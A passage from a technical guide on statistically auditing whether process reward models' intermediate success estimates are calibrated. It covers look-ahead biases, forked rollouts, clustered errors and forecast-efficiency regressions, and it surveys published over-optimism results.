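The auditor can place checkpoints fairly freely, because skipping some merges short revisions into longer ones that still average zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, note that their test of rational revision works even when forecasters choose when to report, as long as the series ends with the known outcome. The auditor can therefore use a rule such as "read the scorer when its estimate first falls below 0.3", but not "read the scorer at its highest estimate", because nobody can tell which estimate is highest until the response is over. In the two-method problem, the highest estimate before the final judgment averages 0.7, although only half the responses succeed.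 Using a second model to divide finished responses into steps can introduce the same mistake less obviously, since the boundaries it chooses may depend on later text.

The scorer must not have access to later tokens either. In a causal language model, the output at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a single pass over the finished response gives valid estimates at every checkpoint. The scorer in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* works this way. A prompted judge that receives the whole response before grading the third step can use later steps, so its estimate isn't valid for that checkpoint.

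### How later information creates false drift

The most obvious mistake is to sort responses by their final judgment, which is why a perfect scorer averaged only 0.68 at the first checkpoint among the successes in the two-method problem. (Nikulkov's published test separates chosen from rejected responses, which has a similar effect.)

Selection by outcome can also happen before the audit begins. Developers often discard prompts whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, because a model learns little from them in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and the auditor samples four responses. All four are right with probability 0.656, in which case the filter removes the prompt. Only 71% of the remaining responses are right on average, so a correct estimate of 0.9 looks overconfident. An auditor who wants to select prompts by difficulty should use a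 separate batch of responses to choose them.

Response length often carries information about the outcome as well. Suppose that half of a model's responses find the answer and stop after two steps, while the other half get lost and give a wrong answer after four. At step 1 nobody can tell them apart. By step 2 the good responses have finished, so any response still running is certain to fail. A perfect scorer gives these values:

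| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that succeed | 0.5 | 1 (ends) | 1 | 1 |
| Responses that fail | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (ends) |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now suppose the auditor measures position as a fraction of final length. The halfway point is step 1 for the successful responses, where the estimate is 0.5, and step 2 for the failures, where it is 0. The average there is 0.25, so the scorer's estimates seem to rise by 0.25 on average before the end. But identifying the halfway point requires knowing when a response will stop, which here reveals whether it will succeed.

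Dropping finished responses distorts the average revision even more. An auditor comparing step 1 with step 2 might keep only the responses still running at step 2, since the others have no new reasoning to score. That discards every success, and the average revision becomes −0.5. Scoring finished responses as zero at step 2 also gives −0.5. Zero is a convention in reinforcement learning, where a value counts only the reward still to come, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) defines the value of a finished response this way. An audit table needs the finished response's final judgment instead.

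A filter is safe if the auditor could have applied it at the checkpoint, before any more text appeared. Most unsafe filters have a safe replacement:

| Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|
| Responses that end in a right answer | Responses with a current estimate above 0.7 |
| 40% of the final length | 400 tokens so far, or 40% of the length limit |
| Responses still running at the next checkpoint | Responses still running at this checkpoint |
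| Responses with a large revision still to come | Responses with a large revision already |

Selecting responses whose estimate exceeds 0.7 at the third checkpoint is safe for studying how the estimates change afterward, but not for studying how they reached that level. Augenblick and Rabin faced a similar choice with betting data. When a match had several possible results to bet on, they kept the one whose first odds were closest to even. They warn against picking the one with the most trading over the whole match, because trading volume might be related to how much the odds moved.

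### Preference pairs and responses from other policies

Preference datasets are large and often public, but they are not samples from a policy. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response, possibly from different models, and the labels depend on the complete texts. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, and the dataset's builders keep one right and one wrong response. The correct estimate at the start is 0.8, but half of the responses in the dataset fail, so a perfect scorer's average estimate seems to drift down by 0.3. Conversely, a scorer could pass a test on held-out pairs and still drift on text from any actual model because, as Nikulkov points out, a scorer trained offline forecasts the continuations in its training data.

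When nobody knows how a dataset's builders selected its responses, the auditor needs fresh samples. Reweighting is an alternative if a known policy wrote the responses, nobody selected them by outcome, and the auditor can compute the probability of each token. Let $\pi$ be the policy in the hypothesis and $\mu$ the policy that wrote the data. For the next chunk of text $c$,

$$E_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi(c \mid H_t)}{\mu(c \mid H_t)}\,R_{t+1} \,\Big|\, H_t\right] = E_\pi[R_{t+1} \mid H_t].$$

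The auditor multiplies each revision by this ratio. The auditor doesn't need to weight the prefixes, because under the hypothesis the expected revision is zero after each one. However, $\mu$ must give some probability to everything $\pi$ might write. This condition fails if $\mu$ sampled only from the most likely tokens and $\pi$ does not.

Reweighting works best over short stretches. Suppose the ratio for each token is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. Its mean square is 1.01, so the data needed for a given precision grows by roughly that factor with every token. The auditor needs about 1.6 times as much data for a 50-token step, and about 21,000 times as much for a terminal error with 1,000 tokens still to come.

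If the two policies are almost identical, the auditor can instead bound the false drift. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected revision over one token is at most twice the total variation distance between the policies' next-token probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. A distance of 0.002 allows a drift of up to 0.004 per token, which could add up to 0.2 over 50 tokens.

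### Single responses or forked rollouts

The design that takes the least compute uses many single responses, and the final judgment of each response is used for all the checkpoints along it. But a single right-or-wrong result reveals little about any one prefix, so the auditor can only test averages over many prefixes.

In a forked design, the auditor returns to a prefix, samples $K$ completions from it, and averages their final judgments. If the true success probability is $V$, this average has variance

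$$\frac{V(1-V)}{K}.$$

With $V = 0.5$ and $K = 8$, the standard deviation is about 0.18. Six or more successes out of eight would occur 14% of the time, so a result of 0.75 is weak evidence against an estimate of 0.5. Each rollout must also keep the original length limit, so if the limit is 8,000 tokens, a fork at token 3,000 gets 5,000 more.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used forks both to replace a value model in training and to measure the value model's accuracy. For training, they sampled nine rollouts per reasoning step, which gives an average with a standard deviation of up to 0.17. For measurement, they sampled 256, which lowers that maximum to 0.03. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the 256-rollout average. Even a perfect estimate of 0.5 would be counted as wrong about 12% of the time because of noise in that average.

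Forks also protect against look-ahead errors because, once the prefix is fixed, new rollouts are independent of how the original response ended. The auditor can therefore group prefixes by any property of the original response, and a perfect scorer's estimates will still match the rollout rewards on average. Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted errors by position as a fraction of the original response's final length. This would make an unbiased scorer look biased if they had used single responses, but it doesn't when they use new rollouts.

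Forking a response with eight rollouts at each of ten checkpoints produces 80 extra completions. If each one covers half a response on average, the auditor generates about 40 times as much additional text as the original response contained. An auditor estimating a scorer's average error would do better to use that computation on new prompts, because extra rollouts reduce only the noise at prefixes already in the sample. Forks are worthwhile when the auditor needs to know about particular prefixes, for example whether a sudden drop in the estimate was justified.

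The auditor should store the number of successes and the number of rollouts. The training data for *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* contain the number of successes out of 16 rollouts. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) records only whether any of five continuations succeeds, which isn't enough to recover the proportion that succeeded.

The auditor can also use the counts to correct for noise, which inflates the mean squared gap between a scorer and the rollout averages by $V(1-V)/K$ on average. If $\hat V$ is the rollout average at a prefix, then $\hat V(1-\hat V)/(K-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of this excess, and the auditor can subtract it. Treating the rollout averages themselves as a series of estimates is riskier, since their noise adds to the apparent movement.

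### Counting prompts, not rows

An audit with 500 prompts, 4 responses to each and 10 checkpoints per response produces 20,000 rows but only 500 independent clusters. If the scorer overrates one problem, it will probably do so at several checkpoints and in all four responses. Terminal errors from the same response are related for another reason, because they share all the later revisions. (A perfectly efficient scorer's revisions would be uncorrelated even within a prompt, but the auditor can't assume efficiency when calculating how large the drift might be.)

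With $m$ rows per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of an average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent rows. For $m = 40$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 4.9, so the 20,000 rows contain about as much information as 4,100 independent ones. Real correlations can be much higher. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors from 2.4 to 12.4 in an experiment with 13 repetitions of each of 36 coding tasks, and concludes that adding tasks, but not repetitions, would have increased power.

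The standard correction is to add up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them. If $u_{gi}$ is the revision or error in row $i$ of prompt $g$, $\bar u$ is the overall mean and $n$ is the number of rows, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_i (u_{gi} - \bar u)\Big)^2}.$$

When the deviations within a prompt share a sign, they add up and the standard error grows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends an equivalent formula for language-model benchmarks. On a reading test where many questions shared a passage, that formula raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

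A bootstrap does the same for statistics that have no simple formula. The auditor draws 500 prompts with replacement, takes all 40 rows each time a prompt is drawn, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that resamples whole clusters this way. The auditor could also use a regression with a separate random intercept for each prompt, but this assumes the same correlation within every prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking that assumption by comparing the regression's results with those from the clustered formula.

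Prompts may not be independent of each other either. One of Miller's examples is a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, which makes 2,500 prompts but only 250 clusters. Sometimes rows are related in two ways. Augenblick and Rabin had 593,218 probability judgments from 3,408 people about only 291 events, so they clustered by both person and event. An audit that combined a set of topics with a set of prompt templates would need to cluster by both topic and template.

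Economists have usually had far fewer events. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling forecasts across events because each event had too few forecasts for a powerful test. An auditor can pool across prompts for the same reason, and can generate as many responses as the budget allows.

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest drift worth detecting. At the first checkpoint of the two-method problem, the terminal error has a standard deviation of 0.4. With 500 prompts, 4 responses to each and a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same prompt, the standard error of the mean is 0.011. A test at the 5% level then has an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of about 0.032. Spreading the same 2,000 responses over 2,000 prompts would lower the detectable drift to 0.025.

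### Testing the pipeline on a simulated scorer

Mistakes in data handling are hard to spot by reading code, so a better check is to run the whole pipeline on a simulated scorer that is efficient by construction. For example, each prompt can start with a probability that is a multiple of 0.1. The estimate then moves up or down by 0.1 with equal chance at each checkpoint, and stops if it reaches 0 or 1. When the response ends, the simulation draws a final judgment of 1 with probability equal to the last estimate. Responses with high estimates should be more likely to end at each checkpoint. Otherwise length would be unrelated to success, and the simulation could not expose an error in how the pipeline handles length.

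The auditor then generates 1,000 datasets of the same size as the real one and applies the planned test to each. A valid test at the 5% level should reject the null hypothesis in about 50 of them, and a count from 36 to 64 is consistent with chance. Chandrahas ran a similar check on the library's confidence intervals with 200 synthetic datasets.

Simulations like this have revealed serious problems in standard tests. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 belief series that followed Bayes' rule exactly. An ordinary test for correlation between successive revisions wrongly rejected 67% of these sets, and two common tests that use several earlier revisions rejected all of them. These tests assume that revisions are always about equally variable, but a forecaster who is nearly certain makes only small ones. A version that allows for unequal variability performed much better, but when each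 piece of evidence was highly informative, it still wrongly rejected 37% of samples of 10 series, compared with 7% of samples of 100.

Rare failures can mislead a test even in fairly large samples. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless a gaffe ruins the campaign. Each day without a gaffe raises the chance of winning slightly, and a gaffe cuts it to zero. A model that seldom makes a fatal error would produce the same pattern. If one response in a thousand contains such an error, a sample of 500 independent responses has a 61% chance of containing none. Every revision in the sample could then be a small rise, and a test of the average revision would reject a perfect scorer with high confidence. The auditor can estimate how often the test makes this mistake by including such errors in the simulation.

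The auditor can also check that the pipeline detects a bad scorer by pulling every simulated estimate a third of the way toward 0.5, like the inefficient scorer in the worked example, and leaving the final judgments alone. If high and low estimates are equally common, the average terminal error stays at zero, because the errors for estimates above 0.5 cancel those for estimates below it. A pipeline that tests only the overall average will therefore miss the defect, however many prompts it uses, but separating the rows by their current estimate will reveal it.

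## Comparing intermediate estimates with the final judgment

A regression can show whether a scorer's errors depend on its current estimate. It requires only the estimate at one checkpoint and the final judgment. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) developed the regression for business forecasts in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*.

### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

At a given checkpoint, the auditor regresses the final judgment $Y$ on a constant and the estimate $S_t$:

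$$Y = a + b\,S_t + e.$$

If the scorer is efficient, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. Least squares gives

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, S_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(S_t)} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y - S_t,\, S_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(S_t)}, \qquad a = E[Y] - b\,E[S_t].$$

An efficient scorer's terminal error is uncorrelated with everything in the prefix, including the estimate, so the last term of $b$ is zero. The error also averages zero, so $a$ is zero. The auditor tests both values jointly and looks at them separately if the joint test fails.

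The estimate must be on the right-hand side of the regression. Mincer and Zarnowitz put it there because a forecast is available before the outcome. If the variables were swapped, even a perfect scorer would fail, because its slope at the first checkpoint of the two-method problem would be 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, instead of 1. This order also suits rollouts, since sampling noise in a rollout average on the left makes the slope less precise but does not bias it.

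The next table shows what the regression gives for five scorers at that checkpoint, where the true success probability is 0.8 or 0.2.

| Scorer | Estimates | Mean terminal error | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.1 too high | 0.9 or 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Moves half as far from 0.5 as it should | 0.65 or 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Moves one and a half times as far | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
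| Truth plus or minus 0.15 at random | 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 or 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A slope above 1 indicates under-reaction, since the estimates are too close together. A slope below 1 means they are too far apart, either because the scorer over-reacts or because its output contains noise. The slope alone can't distinguish these two causes.

The intercept is the predicted final judgment when the estimate is zero, so it measures average bias only when the slope is 1. The third scorer, for example, has an intercept of −0.5 but no average bias. The mean terminal error is therefore worth reporting alongside the intercept and slope.

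Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts:

$$E[(Y-S_t)^2] = \big(E[Y-S_t]\big)^2 + (1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + (1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance of $Y$ that the regression explains. Replacing each estimate with $a + bS_t$ would remove the first two parts, so they show how much accuracy the scorer loses through bias and a wrong slope. For the third scorer in the table, they are 0 and 0.0225, out of a total of 0.1825.

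Their own data covered nine series of annual forecasts of the US economy, each 10 or 11 years long. All nine slopes were below 1, eight of them between 0.91 and 0.97, and the joint test rejected efficiency in most cases. The rejections were mainly due to bias, since the forecasters had underestimated output and consumption.

### Slopes and calibration curves

A calibration curve compares the same two quantities without assuming a linear relationship. The auditor groups the estimates into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plots the average final judgment in each. An efficient scorer's curve lies on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. The regression line is the best straight-line fit to this curve, so it can miss nonlinear errors. Suppose a scorer returns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the responses succeed 30%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. The regression has an intercept of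 0 and a slope of 1, although every estimate is wrong.

The usual summary of the curve is the *expected calibration error*, the absolute gap between the average estimate and the average judgment in each bin, weighted by the number of estimates in the bin. It has two drawbacks for an audit. It doesn't show whether the scorer was too high or too low, because the absolute value discards the sign. It is also zero for a scorer that returns the overall success rate for every prefix, as *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out. The regression at least exposes such a scorer, because a slope can't be computed from estimates that never vary.

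The auditor should run the regression separately at each checkpoint and include only the responses that are unfinished at that point. Finished responses have zero error by construction, so including them usually pulls the slope toward 1.

The precision of the slope depends on how much the estimates vary. With 2,000 responses to different prompts, the ideal scorer's slope at the first checkpoint of the two-method problem has a standard error of about 0.03. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.3, as they might a few tokens into a response, the standard error would be about 0.22, and a slope of 1.3 would be only weak evidence that the true slope differs from 1.

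### A scorer that reacts half as much as it should

The third scorer in the table deserves a closer look, because many tests of revisions can't detect its error. At every checkpoint it moves half as far from 0.5 as it should:

$$S_t = 0.5 + 0.5\,(M_t - 0.5),$$

where $M_t$ is the true success probability. Over the whole two-method problem, it gives these estimates:

| Checkpoint | True probability | Estimate | Average terminal error |
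|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| First | 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Every row satisfies $E[Y] = -0.5 + 2S_t$, so the slope is 2 at both checkpoints.

Now consider only the *interior* revisions, the ones between checkpoints before the final judgment arrives. From 0.65, the estimate moves to 0.75 or 0.55 with equal chance, which averages 0.65. From 0.35, it moves to 0.45 or 0.25, which averages 0.35. Neither move has any drift, and the same holds in general:

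$$E[S_{t+1} - S_t \mid H_t] = 0.5\,E[M_{t+1} - M_t \mid H_t] = 0.$$

Multiplying a martingale by a constant and adding another constant gives a martingale. The scorer will therefore pass every valid test of whether its interior revisions form a martingale, whatever the predictor and however large the sample. Only the step to the final judgment breaks the pattern, since

$$E[Y - S_t \mid H_t] = M_t - S_t = 0.5\,(M_t - 0.5).$$

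The proof requires the same shrinkage at every checkpoint. If the scorer's estimate moved half as far as it should at the first checkpoint and three-quarters as far at the second, it would rise from 0.65 to an average of 0.725, and a test of interior revisions could detect the drift.

Testing against the scorer's own final score can miss the error too. Suppose the scorer also shrinks its scores for finished responses toward 0.5, returning 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. Its series, including the final score, is then a martingale, and the regression on its own final score has a slope of 1, so only a comparison with an independent label reveals the error.

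### Nikulkov's test on a reward model

The most direct published test of this kind comes from Nikulkov, who trained reward models with extra penalties that pull each token's score toward later ones. An appendix examines how close the resulting scores come to conditional expectations of the model's own final score. It uses three measures:

- *Bias* is the average of the current score minus the final score, and should be zero.
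- *Squared error* is the average squared gap between the two scores, and should shrink as the response gets longer.
- *Residual correlation* is the correlation between the current score and the final score minus the current score, and should be zero.

Nikulkov computed each measure separately for the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset, using 100 buckets, one for each percentile of a response's final length.

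The model at first underestimated chosen responses and overestimated rejected ones, but both biases shrank toward zero as the responses went on. Squared error fell smoothly but did not reach zero, because the score often jumps at the end-of-response token. For rejected responses, the error dropped quickly at first and then more slowly. Nikulkov attributes this to some bad responses containing an early mistake and others never arriving at the right content, which only becomes clear late. The residual correlation was positive, and Nikulkov concluded that the scores are only approximate conditional expectations.

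The bias curves are not evidence against the model, because splitting responses by outcome would produce the same pattern even for a perfect scorer. Each pair contributes one response to each group, so averaging the two curves would remove this effect. Computed on held-out pairs at fixed token counts, the average would fairly test the model on the mixture of text it was trained on, but not on the output of any particular policy.

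The fall in squared error is reassuring but weak evidence, because poor scorers show it too. The half-reacting scorer's error falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.1825 and then 0.1525. The shapes of the separate curves are even harder to interpret. If a problem's success probability starts at 0.8 and moves to 1.0 or 0.6 with equal chance, a perfect scorer's squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.12 over all responses but rises from 0.04 to 0.06 among the successes. The quick and then slow decline for rejected responses could therefore come partly from splitting the responses into groups.

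A bad reward model can also have a low squared error, since shrinking all the scores reduces the error. In one of Nikulkov's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, raising the weight of one penalty from 0.01 to 1 cut the average squared gap between intermediate and final scores from 2.13 to 0.23, but accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.7% to 72.8%.

The positive residual correlation is the most informative result. It implies a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope above 1, which means the intermediate estimates under-react. The chosen-rejected split probably didn't cause it, because splitting by outcome tends to push this correlation down. With a right-or-wrong judgment, every success has a terminal error of $1 - S_t$, so the correlation among successes is −1 even for a perfect scorer. A reward score with many possible values weakens this effect without reversing its usual direction.

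Comparing estimates at the same relative position is a more serious concern. In the earlier model, successful responses stop after two steps and failures stop after four. At the halfway point, a perfect scorer's estimate is 0.5 for the successes and 0 for the failures, and its terminal errors are +0.5 and 0, so estimates and errors have a correlation of +1. This could explain Nikulkov's result only if length is related to the final score *within* the chosen or rejected group. Under-reaction is the more likely explanation, but it is not established because such a relationship is possible. Repeating the test at fixed token counts would show which explanation is correct.

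Reporting the slope would also help. If $Y$ is the model's final score, a correlation $\rho$ corresponds to a slope of $1 + \rho\,\mathrm{SD}(Y-S_t)/\mathrm{SD}(S_t)$, so the same correlation can reflect a small or large under-reaction.

The jump at the end-of-response token is not in itself a defect, because stopping rules out any further changes. In one of Nikulkov's examples, the task is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the score drops when a response goes on to an eleventh. Even a perfect scorer can produce jumps that are upward on average. Suppose a response has just given the right answer. With probability 0.7 it stops and is certainly right, and with probability 0.3 it continues and has a 0.5 chance of being judged right. The correct estimate before the next token is therefore 0.85. Stopping raises it by 0.15 and continuing lowers it by 0.35, so the expected change is zero.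 But the last percentile of a finished response contains only prefixes that were about to stop, so it leaves out the falls. To test the jump fairly, an auditor would return to such prefixes and sample the policy's next token, so that some responses stop and others continue.

### Over-optimism in process reward models

Several papers have compared process reward models' estimates with independent labels, and most found the estimates much too high. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open scorer, on solutions written by six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from AIME, a harder American contest (60 problems from 2024 and 2025). The team sampled eight solutions to each problem, then eight rollouts from every prefix of each solution.

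*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) added two more scorers, ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B. Qiao and colleagues trained a standard process reward model for problems with images and tested it on four benchmarks, with 16 rollouts per prefix. The table gives the range of each scorer's results before correction. The last column is the share of squared error that comes from estimates above the rollout average.

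| Study | Scorer | Problems | Expected calibration error | Share from overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH500 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 71% to 92% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | 0.24 to 0.51 | 97% to 99% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH | 0.17 to 0.44 | 96% to 98% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | 0.56 to 0.77 | over 99% |
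| Ma and colleagues | ReasonEval-7B | MATH | 0.10 to 0.48 | 85% to 98% |
| Ma and colleagues | ReasonEval-7B | AIME | 0.58 to 0.77 | over 99% |
| Ma and colleagues | Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | MATH | 0.03 to 0.34 | 31% to 95% |
| Ma and colleagues | Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | AIME | 0.22 to 0.53 | 78% to 99% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Standard scorer on InternVL3-8B | Four image benchmarks | 0.15 to 0.32 | 82% to 98% |

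The first two papers used different evaluation data, so their figures for the same scorer should not be pooled. On AIME, Park and colleagues measured mean squared errors between 0.19 and 0.41. Rollout noise adds at most 0.031 with eight rollouts, so it accounts for little of that error.

Qiao and colleagues also tested the scorer from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. This scorer learns from the number of successful rollouts and predicts how reliable each estimate is. Its average calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.26 for the standard scorer, so modelling the noise in the labels evidently did not remove the optimism.

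Math-Shepherd on the MATH problems is the exception in the table. When two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, overestimates made up 37% and 31% of its squared error, so most of the error came from underestimates. This would be expected if these models are better at finishing a solution than the model used to produce Math-Shepherd's training labels. On AIME, Math-Shepherd overestimated the same two models.

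Another experiment by Park and colleagues shows how high the estimates are before a model has written anything. They used the scorer's estimate $p$ for the bare problem to choose how many solutions to sample for a 99% chance that at least one would be right. This number is $\log(0.01)/\log(1-p)$, rounded up, which equals 1 only if $p$ is at least 0.99. With the uncorrected scorer, they sampled an average of 1.04 solutions per MATH500 problem, so the scorer must have returned 0.99 or more for at least 96% of the problems. On a single attempt, Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of the problems, and the best of the six models solves 80%.

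No single estimate could be right for all six models, since the scorer's input doesn't identify which of them will write the solution. The size of the gap suggests another cause as well. The labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B combine several sources and were filtered for agreement, so its score may be closer to a judgment of whether the steps so far are correct than to a forecast of whether the final answer will be. A score for "no error so far" should start near 1. These measurements show that reading such scores as success probabilities is unsafe, but not that the scorers do badly at the task they were trained for. They also cover only small open models from 2024 and early 2025.

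### Errors that cancel across checkpoints

The calibration errors in these papers' tables pool prefixes from every stage of a response, so a scorer can appear perfectly calibrated while being wrong at every checkpoint. This would happen if the true success probability were equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 0.8 or 0.2 at a late one, while the scorer returned 0.7 or 0.3 at both.

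| Prefixes | Success rate when the estimate is 0.7 | Success rate when the estimate is 0.3 | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Late | 80% | 20% | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Pooled | 70% | 30% | 0 | 1 |

The scorer over-reacts early and under-reacts late. In the pooled data these errors cancel exactly, so the calibration curve lies on the diagonal and the expected calibration error is zero. The mean terminal error is also zero at both checkpoints, so checking the averages alone would not reveal the problem. But a system that abandons prefixes with estimates below 0.35 would discard early prefixes that still had a 40% chance of success.

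Errors can cancel across types of problem in the same way. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a judge of finished answers once, on 1,024 labelled responses, and then used it to train a small language model. On 5,584 mathematics problems, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. But on the 1,758 of these problems that the model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average score of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. Early and late checkpoints can also contain different mixes of weak and strong responses, for instance if weak responses tend to run longer and so make up more of the late prefixes.

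Pooling also gives a response with 40 steps ten times as much weight as one with four. A scorer that is accurate on short responses but too optimistic on long ones will therefore look worse in the pooled figure than it is on a typical response.

Separate regressions avoid both problems but multiply the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would reject a perfect scorer about 40% of the time. The auditor can instead put all the rows into one regression, with an intercept and a slope for each checkpoint, and cluster the standard errors by prompt. A single joint test then checks whether every intercept is 0 and every slope is 1. If the test rejects, the individual slopes show where in the response the scorer goes wrong.

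## Testing whether a revision can be predicted from earlier estimates

A scorer that under-reacts may be slow, so that its estimates catch up as the response goes on, or it may keep every estimate too close to 0.5 until the end. In the two-method problem, both kinds of scorer can return 0.65 at the first checkpoint when the true value is 0.8. The auditor therefore has to look at the sequence of estimates, because comparing a single estimate with the final judgment can't distinguish the two faults.

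### Three regressions

Let $S_t$ be the scorer's estimate at checkpoint $t$, and let $R_t = S_t - S_{t-1}$ be the revision it has just made. Three regressions use this history:

| Regression | Quantity to predict | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Next revision, $R_{t+1}$ | Latest revision, $R_t$ |
| Coibion-Gorodnichenko | Terminal error, $Y - S_t$ | Latest revision, $R_t$ |
| Martingale Score | Next revision, $R_{t+1}$ | Current estimate, $S_t$ |

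Each regression also has an intercept. The predictors are all known at checkpoint $t$, so if the scorer is efficient, the slope and intercept are zero in all three regressions.

The Nordhaus regression tests whether revisions continue or reverse. A positive slope means a rise tends to precede another rise, so the scorer under-reacted the first time. A negative slope means the scorer tends to reverse part of each revision, which suggests over-reaction.

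*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) used the latest revision to predict the whole remaining error. Nordhaus had already required an efficient forecast's errors, as well as its revisions, to be uncorrelated with past revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko added that, under some assumptions, the size of the regression's slope shows how fast forecasters absorb news.

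He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) developed the Martingale Score for language models in *Martingale Score*. It resembles the Mincer-Zarnowitz test of the current estimate, but uses the next estimate instead of the final judgment. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

### A scorer that closes half the gap

Suppose a scorer starts at 0.5 and, at each checkpoint, moves halfway from its previous estimate to the true success probability. If the model chooses the better method, the true probability is 0.8 and the estimate moves to 0.65, a revision of +0.15. By the second checkpoint, the true probability is 1.0 or 0.6 with equal chance, and the estimate moves to 0.825 or 0.625. These average 0.725, so the second revision averages +0.075. If the model chooses the worse method, the same revisions occur with opposite signs.

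The average second revision is half the first, so the Nordhaus slope is 0.5. The terminal error at the first checkpoint averages $0.8 - 0.65 = 0.15$, the same as the first revision, so the Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope is 1.

The calculation works for any updating rate. Let $g$ be the share of the gap that the scorer closes, and $M_t$ the true success probability:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + g\,(M_t - S_{t-1}).$$

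The revision is then $R_t = g(M_t - S_{t-1})$, and the remaining gap is

$$M_t - S_t = (1-g)(M_t - S_{t-1}) = \frac{1-g}{g}\,R_t.$$

Given the prefix, the final judgment averages $M_t$, so this gap is the expected terminal error. The Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope is therefore $(1-g)/g$. The truth at the next checkpoint also averages $M_t$, and the scorer will close a share $g$ of the gap:

$$E[R_{t+1} \mid H_t] = g\,(M_t - S_t) = (1-g)\,R_t.$$

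The Nordhaus slope is therefore $1-g$. If $g$ is above 1, the scorer overshoots and both slopes are negative.

The Nordhaus slope formula applies only to revisions before the final judgment. The final judgment closes the whole gap instead of a share $g$, so the slope for that last step is $(1-g)/g$. In the two-method problem, pooling the last step with the earlier one would give a slope of 0.70, which matches neither formula, so the auditor should estimate the last step separately.

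Nordhaus noted in the working paper that studying revisions can sometimes give a more powerful test, as it does in this example. With 2,000 responses to different prompts, the Nordhaus slope of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.015, and the Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope of 1 has a standard error of about 0.06. The Nordhaus slope is more standard errors from zero because the next estimate varies much less than a right-or-wrong judgment.

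But the Nordhaus regression can miss a fault. The permanently compressed scorer, whose estimates are half as far from 0.5 as they should be, has a Nordhaus slope of 0 before the final judgment and a Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope of 1. Tests on revisions and tests on errors, which *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) describes as equivalent, are equivalent for slow updating, where either slope determines the other, but not for compression.

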